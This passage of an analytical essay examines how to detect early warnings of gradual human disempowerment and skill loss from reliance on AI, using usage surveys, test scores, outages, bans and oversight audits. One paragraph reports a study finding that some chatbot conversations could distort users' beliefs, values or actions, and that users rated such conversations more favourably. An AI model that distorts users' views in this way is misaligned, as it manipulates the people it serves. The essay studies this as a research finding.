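| AI use | Surveys up to twice a month since early 2026; companies' private logs, continuous since late 2022 at the earliest | Share of work done with AI | New releases and price cuts |
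| Unaided test scores, such as PISA | About every three years since 2000 | Skill without AI | Changes in schools, and the pandemic |
| Trust, in the US General Social Survey | Every one or two years since 1972 | Trust in other people and institutions | Which party is in power |
| Lag between public opinion and policy | One observation per proposed policy, over decades | How quickly policy follows the public | Which issues come up |

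The job-finding rate is the most promising of the labour series because it already measures a recovery. If people who lose their jobs take longer and longer to find new ones while the economy is growing, the process that returns them to work is weakening. That would be worth knowing whether or not there is a fold. However, the rate always falls in recessions, so an analyst would have to compare similar points in different business cycles, and the United States has had only four recessions since the series began.

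Surveys of AI use have a short history, and their methods are still changing. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) describes a first wave that the pollster Blue Rose Research weighted to represent registered voters, whereas Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) draws on a panel run by Ipsos. The surveys are also subject to sampling error. In a poll of about 2,000 adults, a share of 19 per cent is typically off by 0.9 percentage points. If actual use fluctuates around its trend by one percentage point, this error would reduce a true autocorrelation of 0.65 to a measured 0.37 and hide the rise in autocorrelation that the analyst is looking for.

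AI companies' usage logs have almost no sampling error, but each company's logs cover only its own customers. When customers switch to a rival's model, the logs of the company they left look the same as if they had gone back to working without AI.

Unaided test scores measure the right thing, but not nearly often enough. Park and colleagues fitted their model to an international average with seven data points in 19 years, which are enough to show a decline but far too few to estimate autocorrelation. Trust surveys have a few dozen observations, and respondents' trust in government tends to rise when their own party wins.

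The lag between opinion and policy is the signal most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because it measures how readily the state responds to people. Researchers can collect the data. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. But waiting four years for each outcome makes the measure slow, and agreement between policy and opinion does not prove influence. Gilens and Page found that ordinary citizens had almost no independent effect once they allowed for the preferences of the affluent and organised interests. If that is right, influence was already very unequal before AI, and this measure may have little further decline to detect.

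Monitoring all six series would also produce more false alarms. If each series has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the series are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 per cent.

### Taking AI away for a while

Outages, price rises and bans take AI away from people who rely on it, so researchers can measure how long recovery takes instead of inferring it from fluctuations.

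Italy provided an early test in spring 2023, when its data protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, so the recovery probably reflects evasion more than relearning. Their later analysis, of more than 36,000 programmers, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less well on routine tasks. The ban also came only months after ChatGPT's release, when few people could have lost much skill.

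The school bans of 2026 could provide a better test of relearning. *Education Week* reported in September that New York City had banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Researchers could compare New York's eighth-graders with its ninth-graders, whom the ban does not cover. They would need to test both groups without AI at the start and several times afterwards. They would also need to measure how much the students still used AI at home, because the tests would not measure recovery if students had kept using it.

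Park and colleagues propose distinguishing their threshold model from simpler models of fading skill by whether skill recovers after AI is withdrawn. In the simpler models, skill returns towards its old level, whereas in theirs, a population that has lost enough skill is supposed to stagnate. As evidence, they cite the high-school students who used a tutoring version of GPT-4 and "recovered fully", but those students had not declined.

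Their learning equation doesn't predict lasting stagnation if everybody really goes back to unaided work. If one unit of time is one divided by the learning rate, skill that starts at zero reaches 6 per cent after 2 units, 50 per cent after 4.6 and 92 per cent after 7. In Lambiotte's equation, learning is fastest at the start, and skill reaches 86 per cent after 2 units. The first few weeks without AI could therefore show which equation is more accurate. If relearning starts slowly, a short outage will make people look permanently dependent when they are not, and many will give up before they improve.

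Withdrawal tests measure how stable a population's reliance on AI is, not how close a population is to tipping into dependence. If workers return to AI as soon as an outage ends, the AI-reliant state is stable, so a quick recovery is not reassuring here. To find out whether the unaided state is losing resilience, researchers would have to push people towards AI instead, for example by giving those who rarely use it a free month and timing how long their extra use lasts afterwards. If the extra use lasts longer each year, the unaided state is weakening.

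A price change can test for hysteresis itself. Suppose a price cut brings a thousand firms to an AI service, and the price later returns to its original level. If nearly all of them leave, there is little hysteresis. If most stay, either they can't easily go back or they have found the service worth more than they expected. Asking the firms to do a sample of the work without AI would help to distinguish these explanations.

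Organisations can run such tests deliberately. An employer could switch off AI for a day in 50 randomly chosen teams, record how long each takes to return to its usual unaided output, and repeat the test with another 50 teams a year later. If a team's recovery time typically differs from the average by half, the employer could detect a 25 per cent increase with reasonable confidence. This takes one year instead of twenty, and it gives people practice at working without AI. In Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures raised skill 2.7-fold, though this figure depends on the same doubtful assumptions as their threshold.

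### Many places, and the people who still work unaided

Data from many places can also replace a long record. Twenty regions observed for eight quarters give 160 observations. Between two periods of this length, the rise from 0.37 to 0.65 would be about three standard errors. This works only if the regions are alike, lose resilience together and receive separate shocks. But a new AI model reaches all of them on the same day, and if they mostly move together, twenty regions provide little more information than one. Firms or schools that adopt AI at different times for unrelated reasons would make a better sample.

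Present surveys are too coarse to detect the signals. Lazer and colleagues' sample of 38,375 adults includes about 20,000 workers, or roughly 400 per state on average, and a share estimated from 400 people is typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. A sample of that size can show that one state uses AI much more than another, but not whether use in either state fluctuates more slowly than it did before.

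For skill, theory is more useful in deciding whom to monitor. In Lambiotte's model, adoption and average skill are poor predictors of whether a population can return to unaided work, which is a reason to test non-users and recent adopters. In simulations that started with 70 per cent of people using AI, the average skill of the whole population correctly predicted the outcome in 86 per cent of runs, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. A prediction based on adoption, the skills of users and non-users, and the spread of skill within each group was correct in 97 per cent.

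The variation matters because the least skilled non-users tend to adopt AI first, which raises the average skill of those who remain. A profession would need to count the members who still work without AI as well as test them, because their average score could hold steady or rise while the number of people able to teach the others shrank.

Researchers could also monitor the feedbacks themselves. The condition for two stable states in Frigerio and colleagues' model depends on things an employer could measure: how long people keep to one way of working, how fast their skill fades, how much the value of AI-assisted work falls when everyone uses AI, and how often people switch for no particular reason. A few months of observation might show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to produce two stable states. But the model may omit the feedback that causes the trouble. The main advantage of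 autocorrelation is that it needs no such model, but for the same reason it reveals little about what is going wrong.

### Measuring disempowerment directly

In their paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much economic activity and decision-making depends on AI instead of people, and how much of the culture people consume is made by AI. These statistics would be useful, but they measure levels, which can change slowly right up to a fold. Some would also require new accounts, because when a company replaces an employee with an AI system, national statistics record lower wages and higher profits but have no separate line for the income that AI earns.

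In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand, but the rate rose over time, and users rated conversations with greater potential for distortion more favourably. The increase could reflect a change in who uses the chatbot or what they ask it. The ratings are more worrying, because companies would normally respond to users' dissatisfaction, and that balancing feedback seems to be missing here.

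Neither approach measures whether people could take back a decision they had handed over. A better test would be to have officials decide a random sample of cases, such as benefit claims or loan applications, without AI each year, which would also keep them in practice. If officials reverse fewer and fewer of the mistakes that an independent panel finds, their oversight is weakening even though they still sign every decision.

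### Whether a warning would come in time

Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock asked in *Turning back from the brink* (2009) whether warning signals leave enough time to act. In their model of a lake fishery, either angling or building along the shore can cause the fish community to shift. The warning signals became strong only once the shift had begun. Managers could still avert it if angling was the cause, because they can restrict angling at once. Shoreline habitat takes many years to restore, so if building was the cause, managers had to act well before the signals appeared.

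Du Plessis and colleagues express the same problem as an inequality. The time between the warning and the threshold, plus any time afterwards when the shift can still be reversed, must exceed the time needed to decide on a response and for it to take effect. Legislation is often too slow to meet this condition. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations following later. At METR's pace, task length would double nearly 11 times between the Act's proposal and its entry into force.

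An employer can change its rules for AI within a week, and a school district can do so within a term. Warnings are therefore most useful to institutions that can act quickly and have small, well-measured populations, where the signal is also easiest to detect. Parliaments have the most power over AI's effect on income and political influence, but they act slowly and have poor data.

A warning may also fail to bring about cooperation. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the threshold was, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), which reports a later experiment of theirs, found that reducing uncertainty about the threshold's location helped only if little uncertainty remained. Rising autocorrelation in a national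 statistic would leave the location of any AI threshold almost completely uncertain. If these results carry over from the laboratory, such a warning would do little to persuade rival countries or companies to slow down together.

### Precaution without a signal

Some precautions can be worthwhile whatever the signal shows. Suppose a firm spends 0.5 per cent of its output each year on keeping its staff in practice at working without AI. If its AI fails or becomes unaffordable in one year out of 20, and practice reduces that year's loss from 20 per cent of output to 5, the firm avoids an average loss of 0.75 per cent a year, which is more than it spends. It benefits even if skill has no second stable state, because an outage reduces output either way.

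Other measures, such as having doctors do some examinations without AI, are harder to justify. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors' detection rate was 3.2 to 7.6 percentage points higher with AI than without it. If they had done a fifth of their AI-assisted examinations unaided to stay in practice, they would have found polyps in 0.6 to 1.5 fewer patients per hundred. Doctors would miss those polyps to protect against a loss of skill that the trial did not find. Practice on recorded cases might maintain skill about as well without missing patients' polyps.

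Broad restrictions on AI give up much larger benefits, so they need a stronger justification than a weak statistical alarm. Most such alarms are false when transitions are rare, and people who have borne the consequences of several false alarms are less likely to listen to a true one. Responding to one warning can also make the next harder to interpret. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that a policy may make a system steadier by one measure while shrinking its basin of attraction. For example, a wage subsidy might hold employment steady in a profession whose members were forgetting how to work without AI.

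Weak warnings can still justify responses that are cheap and easy to reverse. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend plans that leave options open and can change as evidence comes in, and suggest that forecasters issue a short warning first and a fuller assessment later. If job-finding rates or usage data became worrying, the sensible next step would be to test how people in the relevant occupations perform without AI. This would cost little and give a much clearer answer than waiting for another ten years of data.
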